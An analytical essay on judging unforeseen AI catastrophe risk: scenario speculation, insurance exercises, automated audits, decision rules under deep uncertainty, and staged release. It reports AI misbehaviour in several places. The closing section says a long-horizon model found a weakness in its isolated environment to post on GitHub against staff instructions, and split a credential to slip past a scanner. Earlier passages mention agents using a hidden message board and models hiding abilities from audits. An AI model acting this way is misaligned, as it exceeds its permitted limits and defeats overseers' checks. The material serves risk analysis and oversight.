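Four stories without probabilities don't help a manager decide which one to spend money on. The method that Carpenter and colleagues call "dark speculation" adds the missing numbers, but has different people supply them. It runs in rounds:

1. One team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
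3. The organisers combine these estimates with the record of real events, and publish the story and the new total.
4. The first team writes another story.

The underlying model divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but never seen, and those that "God alone knows". Each new story is supposed to move one catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined group. If that catastrophe later happens, it joins the observed group.

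A story has to explain what causes what. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people travel in the contaminated cars. Because the story has separate steps, readers can look for places where someone could have stopped the attack. The AI company might notice the request, and security agencies might watch the laboratories where the attacker could work. Finding such countermeasures is useful even if every number in the story is wrong.

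The total loss up to time *t* is the sum of the losses from each catastrophe:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes so far and *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the loss from each. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of *λ* a year and do *ξ* of damage on average, the expected loss is *λξ* a year. Carpenter and colleagues estimate this for the observed catastrophes (*O*) and the imagined ones (*I*), and add the two:

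$$\text{estimated annual loss} = \hat\lambda^{O}\,\hat\xi^{O} + \hat\lambda^{I}\,\hat\xi^{I}$$

The hats mark estimates. For observed catastrophes, both figures come from the record. For imagined ones, they come from the underwriters. With several kinds of catastrophe, the estimator adds up one such product for each kind. Some invented numbers for the flaw-finding model show what difference this makes:

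| Event | Status | Rate per year | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at mid-sized companies | Observed | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Attack on the world's servers | Imagined | 0.01 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Leak of unrepaired flaws | Imagined | 0.04 | $500 million | $20 million |
| Theft of the model | Imagined | 0.005 | $2 billion | $10 million |

The estimator gets an average loss of $180 million a year, while someone who used only past events would get $100 million. The two estimates differ much more in spread. If every event of a given kind did the same amount of damage, the standard deviation of the annual loss would be about $71 million for the break-ins alone and about $534 million for all four rows. An insurer that has to survive its worst years would care more about the wider spread than about the higher average.

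### What the advantage depends on

Even people who never hold a speculation exercise will think of some scenarios. If *π* is the proportion of the imagined risk that they notice anyway, the model puts their error at:

$$(\pi - 1)\,\hat\lambda^{I}\,\hat\xi^{I}$$

The three imagined events in the example cost a total of $80 million a year. Someone who notices only a quarter of this risk would underestimate the cost by $60 million a year.

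But the formula measures the error against the estimator's own answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the underwriters had overstated all three probabilities tenfold. The true cost would then be $8 million a year for the imagined events and $108 million for all four rows. An estimate based only on past events would be $8 million too low, while the estimator's answer would be $72 million too high.

Carpenter and colleagues consider errors of this kind by letting the underwriters misjudge losses, but they assume that these mistakes average out to zero. They separately discuss "hyperanxious" estimates, and accept that someone who never heard the story could make a better estimate than someone who did. They hope that sceptical underwriters will correct anxious storytellers. This is plausible, but they present a mathematical model, not a trial. They say the best way to find out whether the method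 is useless is to try it.

The model also assumes that nobody forgets a catastrophe once someone has imagined it, but a longer list of possible harms helps only if it reaches the people who can act on it. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) recalls that the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 lamented a "failure of imagination", but air-defence planners had already rehearsed attacks with airliners. Similarly, a team at OpenAI had noticed the message board weeks before the company's leaders knew of it.

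Detailed stories can also mislead readers, who may find them more convincing than a bare summary even though every extra step makes a story less likely. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1973 that people use the plausibility of the scenarios they think of as a clue to how likely an event is. Naming particular diseases likewise raised the Stanford students' estimates for natural deaths.

Separating the two teams removes one source of bias, since the underwriters have no reason to defend a story they didn't write, but reading the story may still influence their estimates. The organisers could test this by giving half the underwriters the full story and the other half a two-line summary, then asking both groups for the probability of any attack of that general kind. If the first group gave much higher figures, the organisers would know that the writing had influenced them.

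The general kind of attack matters more than the exact scenario, because a bombing on a particular corner at a particular hour has almost no chance of happening. Someone has to decide which other attacks count as similar. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail an underwriter needs to estimate the frequency and severity of such an event.

### The terrorism-insurance exercise

The US government already runs part of this procedure for terrorism. Under a 2002 law, it shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. Since 2016, the Treasury has held a yearly "data call", in which officials describe one imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

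The scenarios are specific. One places a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta and gives the time of day and the wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia, while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers work out how much they would pay and how much the government would pay. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses came to more than $240 billion.

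Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. An estimate for 2017 put the number of insurers above 700. By comparison, 57 firms took part in the 2023 scenario exercises of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The US programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

The essay argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise doesn't support that claim, because insurers estimate only losses, not probabilities. They would report the same loss for a $240 billion attack whether it happened once in 50 years or once in 50,000, although the expected cost would be $4.8 billion a year in the first case and $4.8 million in the second.

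The government could ask insurers about probabilities too, but they would have little to base their answers on. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that insurers lack data on how often AI losses occur and how large they are. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on an aviation reporting system. Such a database would help with common incidents much sooner than with catastrophes that have never happened.

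Loss estimates should carry over to AI more easily. A week without cloud services costs a hospital about the same whether terrorists or AI agents caused the failure. Carpenter and colleagues make a similar argument, though they accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other catastrophes. In that case, an insurer can't simply scale up its estimate for a single city, because the suppliers and repair crews assumed in that estimate might be affected too.

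The exercise also shows how much people draw on past events when they imagine future ones. Dark speculation is partly meant to overcome what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the belief that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. The data centres in the 2026 scenario are a fairly new target, but the hijacked plane comes straight from the 2001 attacks. Progress is also slow, since a list of 50 scenarios would take 50 years to work through at one a year.

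### Starting from the disaster

In a pre-mortem, people suppose a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. Harvard's Belfer Center published one in October 2026 about a major AI-assisted terrorist attack. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explains the results in the Harvard Gazette article *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

The researchers counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They concluded that the AI model used in such an attack would probably either have public weights or be a closed model with poor safeguards. Casper says that removing a public model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that Hugging Face already hosts about 15,000 models altered this way. He thinks there may be a credible risk of a major attack within a year or two, if not already.

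A developer could conclude from this that its own well-protected model isn't the main problem. The conclusion is more useful to a government, because it directs attention to the least protected models. Casper also expects a public model to match the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, since public models have trailed closed ones by about six months. Unlike most claims about catastrophe, this prediction can be tested soon.

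The pre-mortem added less to the list of harms. Casper's main concerns are biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which he notes developers and government institutes already test for. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as roughly as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If AI made a thousand recruiters slightly more persuasive, the result might be many small attacks, each killing fewer than 50 people. A pre-mortem that starts from one major attack would miss them.

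Carpenter and colleagues accept that storytellers may favour dramatic events or the risks they understand best, and recommend teams with varied backgrounds. They also argue that biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. It does add to the list of possible harms, but it may also lead a developer to assign its testers badly. If a developer has ten testers and a frightening story persuades it to move eight of them to biological weapons risks, it may discover fewer harms overall.

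War games can show that the people who would have to respond to a harm aren't ready, even when the players already know what has gone wrong. RAND has run exercises in which people lose control of an AI system, and it concluded that governments had no common framework for analysing or responding to such an event.

### Who else reads the scenarios

Dark speculation includes publishing each story, and the Treasury publishes its attack scenarios with their coordinates. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can read these too. They add that an AI system with harmful aims might learn which actions people had imagined and prepared for, and choose different ones. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this makes it harder for experts to share and combine what they know.

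How much an attacker learns from a scenario depends on what it describes. "A plane explodes over a data centre" is enough for an insurer to estimate the damage, but helps a terrorist very little. The steps that lead to the explosion are more dangerous to publish, but defenders need them to find a place to intervene. A sensible compromise would be to publish the outcome and the estimated damage, and give the steps only to the people who could block them. The forgotten airliner exercise shows that secrecy is also dangerous, so somebody would have to make sure that those people read the scenarios.

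### Searching without a fixed list

Fixed tests check for failures that someone has already named, while in open-ended testing people try things out and follow up on whatever looks odd. Carpenter and colleagues mention MegaSyn, an AI model for designing molecules. Researchers reported in 2022 that it had produced a range of toxic compounds, including the nerve agent VX. A test of how well the model designed useful drugs would not have revealed this.

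AI models can do much of the searching. In a typical automated audit, one model invents a situation and plays the user, the model under test responds, and a third model reads the conversation and flags anything worrying. The first model can then vary the most promising situations and try again. Casper says that the best current training for refusing harmful requests usually takes over a million hours of chip time to find weaknesses automatically and train against them. A thousand chips would need about six weeks to do this. Most of this work finds new ways to cause a failure that someone has already named, such as help with a weapon, so it finds more new attacks than new harms.

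OpenAI's experience gives some evidence that broader searches find more. An automated check of simulated conversations would have caught the calculator trick before release, while a fixed test would have caught it only if the test's writer had already thought of it. People looked at what agents did and found that they were using a message board, which a count of completed tasks would not have revealed.

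Staff can't read every conversation, though, and automated judges make mistakes. Suppose an audit produces a million conversations, of which 20 contain a new kind of failure. The judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Staff must then read 1,016 flagged conversations to find 16 real failures, or about 64 for each one. A judge that flagged fewer conversations would save them time, but the failures it missed might be the unfamiliar ones.

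The judge must also be able to recognise a harm. If it comes from the same company and learned from similar data as the model under test, it may treat that model's bad behaviour as normal. Carpenter and colleagues warn that open-ended testing can't fully reveal abilities that a model conceals, and a model that detects an audit could behave well throughout.

### How much is still missing

None of these methods reliably shows when the list is nearly complete. Carpenter and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop speculating, which is to continue as long as another round is worth more than the resources it takes. But they note that the value of another round depends heavily on what people expect from the next catastrophe nobody has yet imagined. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't help either, because it requires a random sample, and people who search for failures look where they expect to find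 them.

Ecologists have a method that looks more promising. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams of assessors could do the same with harms. If one team lists *a* harms, the other lists *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

$$\text{total} \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

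If two teams each list 20 harms and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The teams have found 30 of them, so about 10 are missing.

This method works only if every harm is about equally easy to find. Suppose there are 100 harms, and each team has a 90% chance of thinking of each of the 20 obvious ones and a 5% chance of thinking of each of the 80 obscure ones. On average, each team lists 22 harms and about 16 appear on both lists, which gives an estimated total of about 30. The two lists together contain about 28 different harms. The assessors would conclude that they had found more than 90% of the harms, when they had found only about 28%.

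Teams that think alike make the estimate less accurate, because they also find the same obscure harms that suit their way of thinking. Two AI auditors built from the same model would be an extreme case. Choosing a biologist, a burglar-alarm engineer and a hospital manager would reduce the overlap, but nobody could tell from their lists alone whether they thought differently enough.

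## Choosing without a single probability

Two teams can compare their lists of harms and still not know how many harms both have missed, but the developer still has to decide whether to release. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without well-founded probabilities, and these rules disagree even on a very small problem.

### Three rules and three answers

Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model considers only three scenarios, exactly one of which will happen. In A the safeguards hold, in B attackers adapt and get around them, and in C a harm occurs that nobody has listed. The assessors put the probabilities at 90%, 9% and 1%, and estimate what each option would be worth to society in each scenario, in millions of dollars. All the numbers are invented, but those for C would be placeholders even in a real assessment, because nobody can put a dollar value on a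 harm that nobody has described.

| Option | A: safeguards hold | B: attackers adapt | C: unlisted harm | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 200 | −200 | −1,000 | 152 | −1,000 | 980 |
| Restricted release | 150 | 10 | −150 | 134.4 | −150 | 130 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | −20 | −0.2 | −20 | 200 |

Expected value is the average of the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Full release has the highest, at $152 million.

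A developer who follows the maximin rule compares only the worst payoff of each option and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. Here that option is holding back, which loses at most $20 million.

The third rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same scenario. If the safeguards hold, restricted release earns $150 million when full release would have earned $200 million, a regret of $50 million. If the unlisted harm occurs, restricted release loses $150 million when holding back would have lost $20 million, a regret of $130 million. The other two options have larger maximum regrets, so this rule favours restricted release.

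Neither maximin nor regret requires probabilities, which makes both attractive when the 1% is a guess. But a developer who follows either one also ignores the 90%, which may be a fairly good estimate.

### The case for precaution

Under a common version of the precautionary principle, regulators don't have to wait for scientific certainty before they act against a serious threat. Under maximin, a stricter and more exact version, they choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. An article published by Lawfare, a website about law and national security, recommends maximin for AI. It argues that policymakers should use this rule instead of waiting for better numbers when a new technology poses a more than trivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify the costs and benefits.

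The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is much less keen on the rule. In *Maximin* (2019), he calls it a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He allows four exceptions. In the first two, the worst case is either fairly likely, or improbable but bad enough to dominate the expected value. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis could support the same decision in both. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are more common than in a normal distribution. Supporters of maximin for AI usually rely on these last two.

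Even there, the rule leaves out what people give up. By holding back, the developer gives up $150 million in the most likely scenario to avoid losing an extra $130 million in the least likely one. It would still hold back if restricted release were worth $150 billion when the safeguards hold. Sunstein adds that a technology with unknown dangers may also bring "miracles", benefits that are just as hard to foresee.

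The answer also depends on which scenarios the assessors list. Restricted release has the best worst case, a gain of $10 million, until column C is included, when holding back has the best worst case instead. The assessors might then add a scenario in which a rival releases a similar model without safeguards and defenders have had no head start. If holding back would lose $400 million in that scenario and restricted release would lose $60 million, restricted release would again have the best worst case.

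The regret rule is just as sensitive to which scenarios are included. Suppose the assessors add a scenario with a previously unlisted benefit, worth $2 billion under full release, $500 million under restricted release and nothing if the developer holds back. The largest regret for restricted release rises to $1.5 billion, and full release now has the smallest maximum regret, at $980 million. Someone who wants a particular answer from either rule can often get it by adding one extreme scenario.

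In *'We simply do not know'*, an essay on Knightian uncertainty in regulation, Sunstein sets aside cases of ignorance, where regulators don't know the kind or size of the harm. Column C is such a case, and Carpenter and colleagues see frontier AI the same way. Maximin is hardest to apply here because the worst case is whatever number the assessors wrote in column C.

*Introduction* (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, 2022), an overview of research on severe uncertainty, questions whether the precautionary principle suits many new technologies. Its usual versions deal with scientific uncertainty, but new technologies also raise questions that science alone can't answer. For example, no experiment can settle how much risk to hospitals is acceptable in return for safer software elsewhere.

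Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, starts from much the same uncertainty as the Lawfare article but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses, along with ways to remedy harm afterwards. This seems sensible for break-ins at mid-sized companies, where a court can order compensation, but it is a poor answer to a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay.

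### The probability at which the choice changes

A developer can keep expected value without relying on the 1%. Let *c* be the probability of the unlisted harm. If B stays at 9%, A has a probability of 0.91 − *c*, and the expected values are:

$$\text{full release} = 164 - 1{,}200c, \qquad \text{restricted release} = 137.4 - 300c$$

Full release is the best option when *c* is below about 3%, restricted release is best from there up to 49%, and holding back is best above that. Regulators use a similar method, called break-even analysis, when an important number is missing.

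Assessors then only have to judge whether a harm that nobody has thought of is more or less likely than 3%, which is easier than estimating its exact probability. If one assessor says 0.1% and another says 2%, their estimates differ by a factor of twenty, but both would choose full release. The developer can focus on disagreements about whether the probability is above or below 3%.

Past experience may settle that. If 3 of the developer's 20 serious incidents were missing from its earlier assessments, and one release in ten leads to a serious incident, the chance that a release leads to one missing from its assessment is about 1.5%. But with only 20 incidents, the share that assessors miss could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, so the chance could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.8%. Full release looks better, but not by a safe margin.

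The switching point also depends on the other estimates. Raising the probability of B from 9% to 15% lowers it to 1.2%, and if B's probability is above about 19%, restricted release is better even if C is impossible. A 1% chance of the unlisted benefit would raise the switching point to 4.6%.

The size of the unlisted harm matters most. The next table assumes that restricted release always suffers 15% of the loss under full release, as it does in the payoff table:

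| Loss from the unlisted harm under full release | Probability at which restricted release becomes better |
|---|---|
| $300 million | 8.7% |
| $1 billion | 3.0% |
| $5 billion | 0.6% |
| $100 billion | 0.03% |

Nobody could say with confidence that the chance of an unlisted harm is below 0.03%. So if the developer thinks such a harm could plausibly cost $100 billion, it should restrict access. If it thinks the harm would cost at most a few hundred million dollars, it can probably release the model fully. The assessors still have to judge the size of the harm, but they don't have to claim to know its probability.

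### Ranges of probability

Another approach is to give each scenario a range of probabilities. Climate scientists have disagreed about whether to assign probabilities at all. Around 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over a century without saying which values were more likely. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), critics warned that readers would pick a scenario arbitrarily or treat all of them as equally likely, and two teams published their own probability ranges. Defenders replied that no method of assigning probabilities to century-long forecasts was accepted widely enough.

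The critics had a point. If a reader gave each scenario in the payoff table a probability of one third, full release would have an expected value of minus $333 million, and restricted release would have the highest, at $3 million. That reader would have raised the chance of an unlisted harm from 1% to 33% without any evidence.

Suppose the assessors will say only that B has a probability of 5% to 15% and C of 0.5% to 5%. The expected value of full release is then between $80 million and $174 million, and that of restricted release is between $114 million and $141.5 million. Holding back always loses a little, so it is worse than restricted release for every combination of probabilities in these ranges. The developer can therefore rule it out without settling on a single probability for B or C.

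The IPCC describes two families of rules for choosing among options at this point. One family still gives each option a single score. A cautious developer could score each option by its lowest expected value and choose restricted release, which scores $114 million against $80 million for full release. A bolder developer could score each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values, and would choose full release if the highest value got more than about 51% of the weight.

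The other family accepts that some options can't be ranked. Here full release is better for some of the probabilities and restricted release is better for others, so neither ranks above the other. The developer still has to act, and it could keep its current policy unless another option is better across all the ranges. A developer that had already restricted access would then keep the restrictions, while one that had already released the same model fully would leave it available, because they started with different policies.

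### How wrong the estimates can be

Using Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, an analyst starts from a best estimate and works out how wrong it can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. She first sets a critical requirement, the least the decision has to achieve. She then increases the assumed error in the estimate step by step, calculates each option's worst result at each step, and notes where each option stops meeting the requirement. The option that can withstand the largest error is the most robust.

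Suppose the estimates for B and C could both be too low by the same factor. The table shows the largest factor at which each option still meets the requirement:

| Required expected value | Full release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | 1.25 | Fails even if the estimates are right |
| $100 million | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| $0 | 4.2 | 9.6 |

Holding back misses all three requirements, though only narrowly in the last case.

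Full release looks better the more the developer needs, and the ranking changes when that need reaches about $126 million. Ben-Haim calls this "preference reversal" and regards it as a general feature of decisions under uncertainty. A company that would collapse without a large success has a reason to gamble, while one that only needs to avoid a loss should choose the option that tolerates more error.

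He also argues that the more robust option is often the one more likely to meet the requirement, even though the method uses no probabilities for the errors. In his simplest case, one option's result is certain. If that result meets the requirement, choosing it can't fail, and if it doesn't, the alternative is no less likely to succeed. He accepts that this link between robustness and success doesn't always hold.

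To use maximin, an analyst needs to know a meaningful worst case. Ben-Haim designed info-gap theory for situations where she can't say how large the error might be, which seems to suit an unlisted harm. However, its calculation still uses a worst case at every step. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a critic's website, finds something "suspect" in how people interpret the theory. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has called it "voodoo decision making" and objects that it tests robustness only near the first estimate.

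Ben-Haim replies that if an option can withstand a very large error, confidence in it isn't limited to probabilities near the estimate. This reply works for restricted release when the requirement is zero. The option would still meet the requirement if B and C were both more than nine times as likely as the assessors think, and that range covers almost every possibility. The reply works less well when the requirement is $100 million. The option can then withstand a 3.2-fold error, which covers an unlisted harm with a probability of up to 3.2%, but if the 1% estimate had no basis, a critic could just as reasonably have started from 5%.

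### Testing options against many futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making, which relies less on a starting estimate. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the basic idea: run models over many sets of assumptions instead of using them to describe one best-estimate future. Analysts have applied the method to water supplies, climate policy and the US terrorism-insurance programme.

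Analysts begin with some options and a definition of success. A computer then calculates how each option performs in thousands of possible futures. They look for what the failures have in common, use that to improve the options, and run the test again. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this a "stress test" and emphasizes that the aim is a better decision, not a better prediction.

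Suppose a computer evaluates the payoff table for combinations of probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 30% for B and 0 to 10% for C. The developer counts an expected value of at least $100 million as a success. Full release succeeds in 35% of these combinations, restricted release in 81%, and holding back in none. Restricted release fails only when B is above about 14% and C is above about 2.7%, and it still succeeds in some of those cases.

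The developer could therefore try to make restricted release less vulnerable to attackers who adapt. For example, it could pay maintainers to repair flaws faster, which would cost $5 million if the safeguards hold but raise the payoff in scenario B from $10 million to $60 million. Restricted release would then succeed in 93% of the futures instead of 81%. Its expected value at the original probabilities would still be exactly $134.4 million, so comparing expected values alone would not reveal the improvement.

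These percentages are shares of the futures that the analysts chose to include, not probabilities of success. If the analysts had considered values of C only up to 5% instead of 10%, full release would have succeeded in 58% of the futures and the original restricted release in 96%, though the ranking would have stayed the same.

Counting successes also hides how bad the failures are. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) draws partly on voting theory to examine the philosophical case for robust satisficing, the norm of choosing an option that does well enough across many futures. If each future had one vote, a future in which the developer narrowly missed its target would count as much as one in which hospitals across the country shut down.

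In AI policy, people have mostly used the idea without the computation. A 2026 essay, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, proposes large-scale simulations of this kind and reports finding no earlier examples. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue qualitatively that the United States should avoid strategic disaster whatever course advanced AI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their strategy doesn't aim to win the race to build advanced AI or to slow its development.

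The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a different test, in which anyone who proposes a policy tries to write a plausible story where it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. A story can expose a gap that a table of payoffs would miss, such as an agency without the staff to carry out the inspections it promises. But one favourable story is little evidence of how the policy would do in other futures, so the two tests would work better together.

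For column C, the computer can vary the probability and the cost, but it can't simulate how the harm would happen or which repair would prevent it.

### Shackle's potential surprise

Shackle replaced probability with potential surprise, which measures how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred, given how she sees the world today. Derbyshire scores it from 0, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible because little or nothing stands in its way, to 10, for one that seems impossible. Assessors therefore have to look for obstacles to an outcome instead of causes that would make it likely.

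Few people use the theory. Andreoletti and colleagues call it largely forgotten, although in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered it the only fully formalised approach to such decisions that didn't use probability. Derbyshire searched the website of *Risk Analysis* for Shackle's name and theory and found only two earlier papers, both of which Derbyshire himself had written or co-written.

The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. Someone can fully believe in only one outcome but can disbelieve in any number of them, and disbelieving in one doesn't affect the others. Suppose the assessors rate A 0, B 3 and C 6. If a reviewer then suggests a leak of unrepaired flaws and the assessors rate it 2, the other three ratings can stay the same.

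Ratings also combine differently from probabilities. An attack that needs several steps is as surprising as its most surprising step, and if there are several routes, the least surprising route counts. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the surprise at route *i* opening up and *z<sub>i</sub>* the surprise at the attack succeeding once it has, the surprise at the attack is:

$$Y = \min_i \, \max(y_i, z_i)$$

Suppose attackers could either use the model to find a new flaw (difficulty 3) and exploit it before anyone repairs it (6), or steal the list of unrepaired flaws (5) and then use it (1). Each route is rated by its hardest step, so the first rates 6 and the second 5. The attack rates 5 because it takes the rating of its easiest route. Making new flaws harder to exploit wouldn't change that, because attackers could still use the stolen list. But an attack with ten separate routes that each rate 5 also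 rates 5, although a developer should worry more about ten such routes than about one.

To choose between options, a decision-maker imagines the possible outcomes of each, rates how surprising each outcome would be, and estimates its gain or loss. For every option, she then picks two focal outcomes, the gain and the loss that most attract her attention. She compares these pairs and chooses the option whose mix of gain and loss she likes best.

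In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur considers investing $5,000. Her focal loss is $10,000 with a surprise of about 3, and her focal gain is $25,000 with a surprise of about 4. She would make the same comparison for each of her other opportunities.

How strongly an outcome grips someone depends on its size and its surprise, and people differ in how they combine the two. One simple possibility is to multiply the payoff *x* by a factor that falls as the surprise *y* rises:

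$$\text{pull} = |x| \times \left(1 - \frac{y}{10}\right)$$

With ratings of 0, 3 and 6, the payoff table gives these pairs:

| Option | Focal gain | Pull | Focal loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | $200 million, surprise 0 | 200 | $1 billion, surprise 6 | 400 |
| Restricted release | $150 million, surprise 0 | 150 | $150 million, surprise 6 | 60 |
| Holding back | None | 0 | $20 million, surprise 6 | 8 |

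If the developer cares equally about gains and losses, it chooses restricted release, where the gain exceeds the loss by 90. It would choose full release only if gains mattered about seven times as much as losses, and would hold back only if losses mattered about three times as much as gains.

Only the two focal outcomes affect the choice. Under full release, the $200 million loss if attackers adapt doesn't count, because the larger loss attracts more attention. This keeps extreme outcomes in view, which Derbyshire wants for irreversible decisions, but it also means that the developer could ignore a much more likely harm. When harms come in different units, such as deaths and lost income, Derbyshire suggests ranking the criteria by importance and checking the options against each in turn.

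### Does it solve the problem of the residual?

Derbyshire claims that potential surprise overcomes the problem of the residual, the entry for "anything else". He is right that assessors don't have to lower the ratings of the old harms when they add a new one. But this advantage is smaller than his claim suggests, because adding a harm to a probability assessment doesn't always lower the probabilities of the named harms either. He also accepts that the old ratings must change if the new harm affects the reasoning behind them.

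The assessors still have to rate the residual. They would normally ask what could prevent an outcome, but they can't name the obstacles to a harm they haven't thought of. The most natural rating is therefore 0, meaning no surprise. Shackle's axioms allow this. They require at least one possibility in a complete list to be rated 0, and they permit that rating for every possibility or for the residual alone.

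If every surprise rating is 0, the ratings no longer distinguish the outcomes, and the developer can only compare the best and worst payoffs, which does not require Shackle's theory. Full release could gain $200 million or lose $1 billion, restricted release could gain or lose $150 million, and holding back could gain nothing or lose $20 million. A developer that cares equally about gains and losses would choose restricted release. One that gives losses just over 15% more weight would hold back.

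A higher rating for the residual can change the decision. If the developer gives losses one and a half times as much weight as gains, it should hold back when the residual's rating is below about 2.3 and choose restricted release when it is above that. The theory doesn't determine whether the right rating is 2 or 3, just as probability theory didn't determine whether the right probability was 1% or 5%. The economist Lucien Foldes noted in 1958 that potential surprise is purely psychological, with no outside standard such as draws from an urn. A probability is easier to question, because with enough cases people can compare it with what happened. Derbyshire also offers no evidence that people who give "anything else" too little probability would rate its potential surprise more accurately.

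The third step also requires the decision-maker to imagine the impact of each outcome, which she can't do for an outcome she hasn't imagined. If she enters the same loss, say $10 billion, for all three options, the losses cancel out and she should choose full release because it has the largest gain. If she instead assumes that restricted release would limit the damage, the answer can reverse. Expected value has the same weakness, because a loss equally large and equally likely under every option can't affect the choice.

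So the difference in how bad an unlisted harm would be under each option matters more to the decision than how likely or surprising the harm is. The developer has some evidence about that difference. Forty vetted firms can do less damage than millions of users, and the developer can cut off the firms' access within hours. These facts limit the harm from causes that nobody has imagined, and the assessors can establish them without putting a number on the residual.

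## Releasing in steps and revising the assessment

A developer that can cut off access within hours doesn't have to forecast everything before it releases a model. It can let a few people use the model, watch what happens, and then decide whether to give more people access. Each step replaces part of the forecast with an observation, but this works only while the developer can still undo a step that goes badly.

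### What a small first stage can show

Suppose the flaw-finding model has a hidden fault that appears once in a million uses and wipes a customer's files each time. In a first stage of three million uses, the fault appears three times on average. The chance that it appears at least once is:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-3} \approx 95\%$$

The arithmetic is the same as for the 3/*n* bound, with real users in place of tests. If the developer had gone straight to 300 million uses, about 300 customers would have lost their files.

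The first stage still misses the fault one time in twenty, so the developer should also grow in steps afterwards. The table assumes stages of 3 million, 30 million and 300 million uses, and a developer that withdraws the model at the end of any stage in which the fault appears:

| Fault appears once in | Chance that the first stage shows it | Chance that the first two stages show it | Average occurrences with stages | Average occurrences in 300 million uses at once |
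|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million uses | 95% | Nearly 100% | 4.5 | 300 |
| 10 million uses | 26% | 96% | 3.6 | 30 |
| 100 million uses | 3% | 28% | 2.5 | 3 |

Releasing in stages prevents most of the harm from the most common fault but very little from the rarest. It also never prevents a fault's first occurrence. That is acceptable when the fault wipes files, but if the first occurrence is a $5 billion attack on the world's servers, the developer learns of the fault too late to prevent the damage.

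The fault also has to appear at small scale, and forty vetted firms don't use a model the way the public does. A fault that appears only when someone asks a question in Portuguese may never come up among them. Staff then have to notice the fault when it appears. If they notice only one occurrence in five, the chance that the first stage reveals it drops from 95% to 45%.

Finally, a stage has to be slow as well as small, so that the developer has time to react. At ten million uses a day, a first stage of three million uses would be over in about seven hours. If staff then took a week to confirm the problem while use continued, about 70 more customers would lose their files. If the three million uses were spread over a month, fewer than one more customer on average would lose files during that week.

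### A model that kept trying

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model whose limited use revealed problems that OpenAI's tests had missed. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI first let some of its own staff use it. In one internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted on GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two to get it past the scanner.

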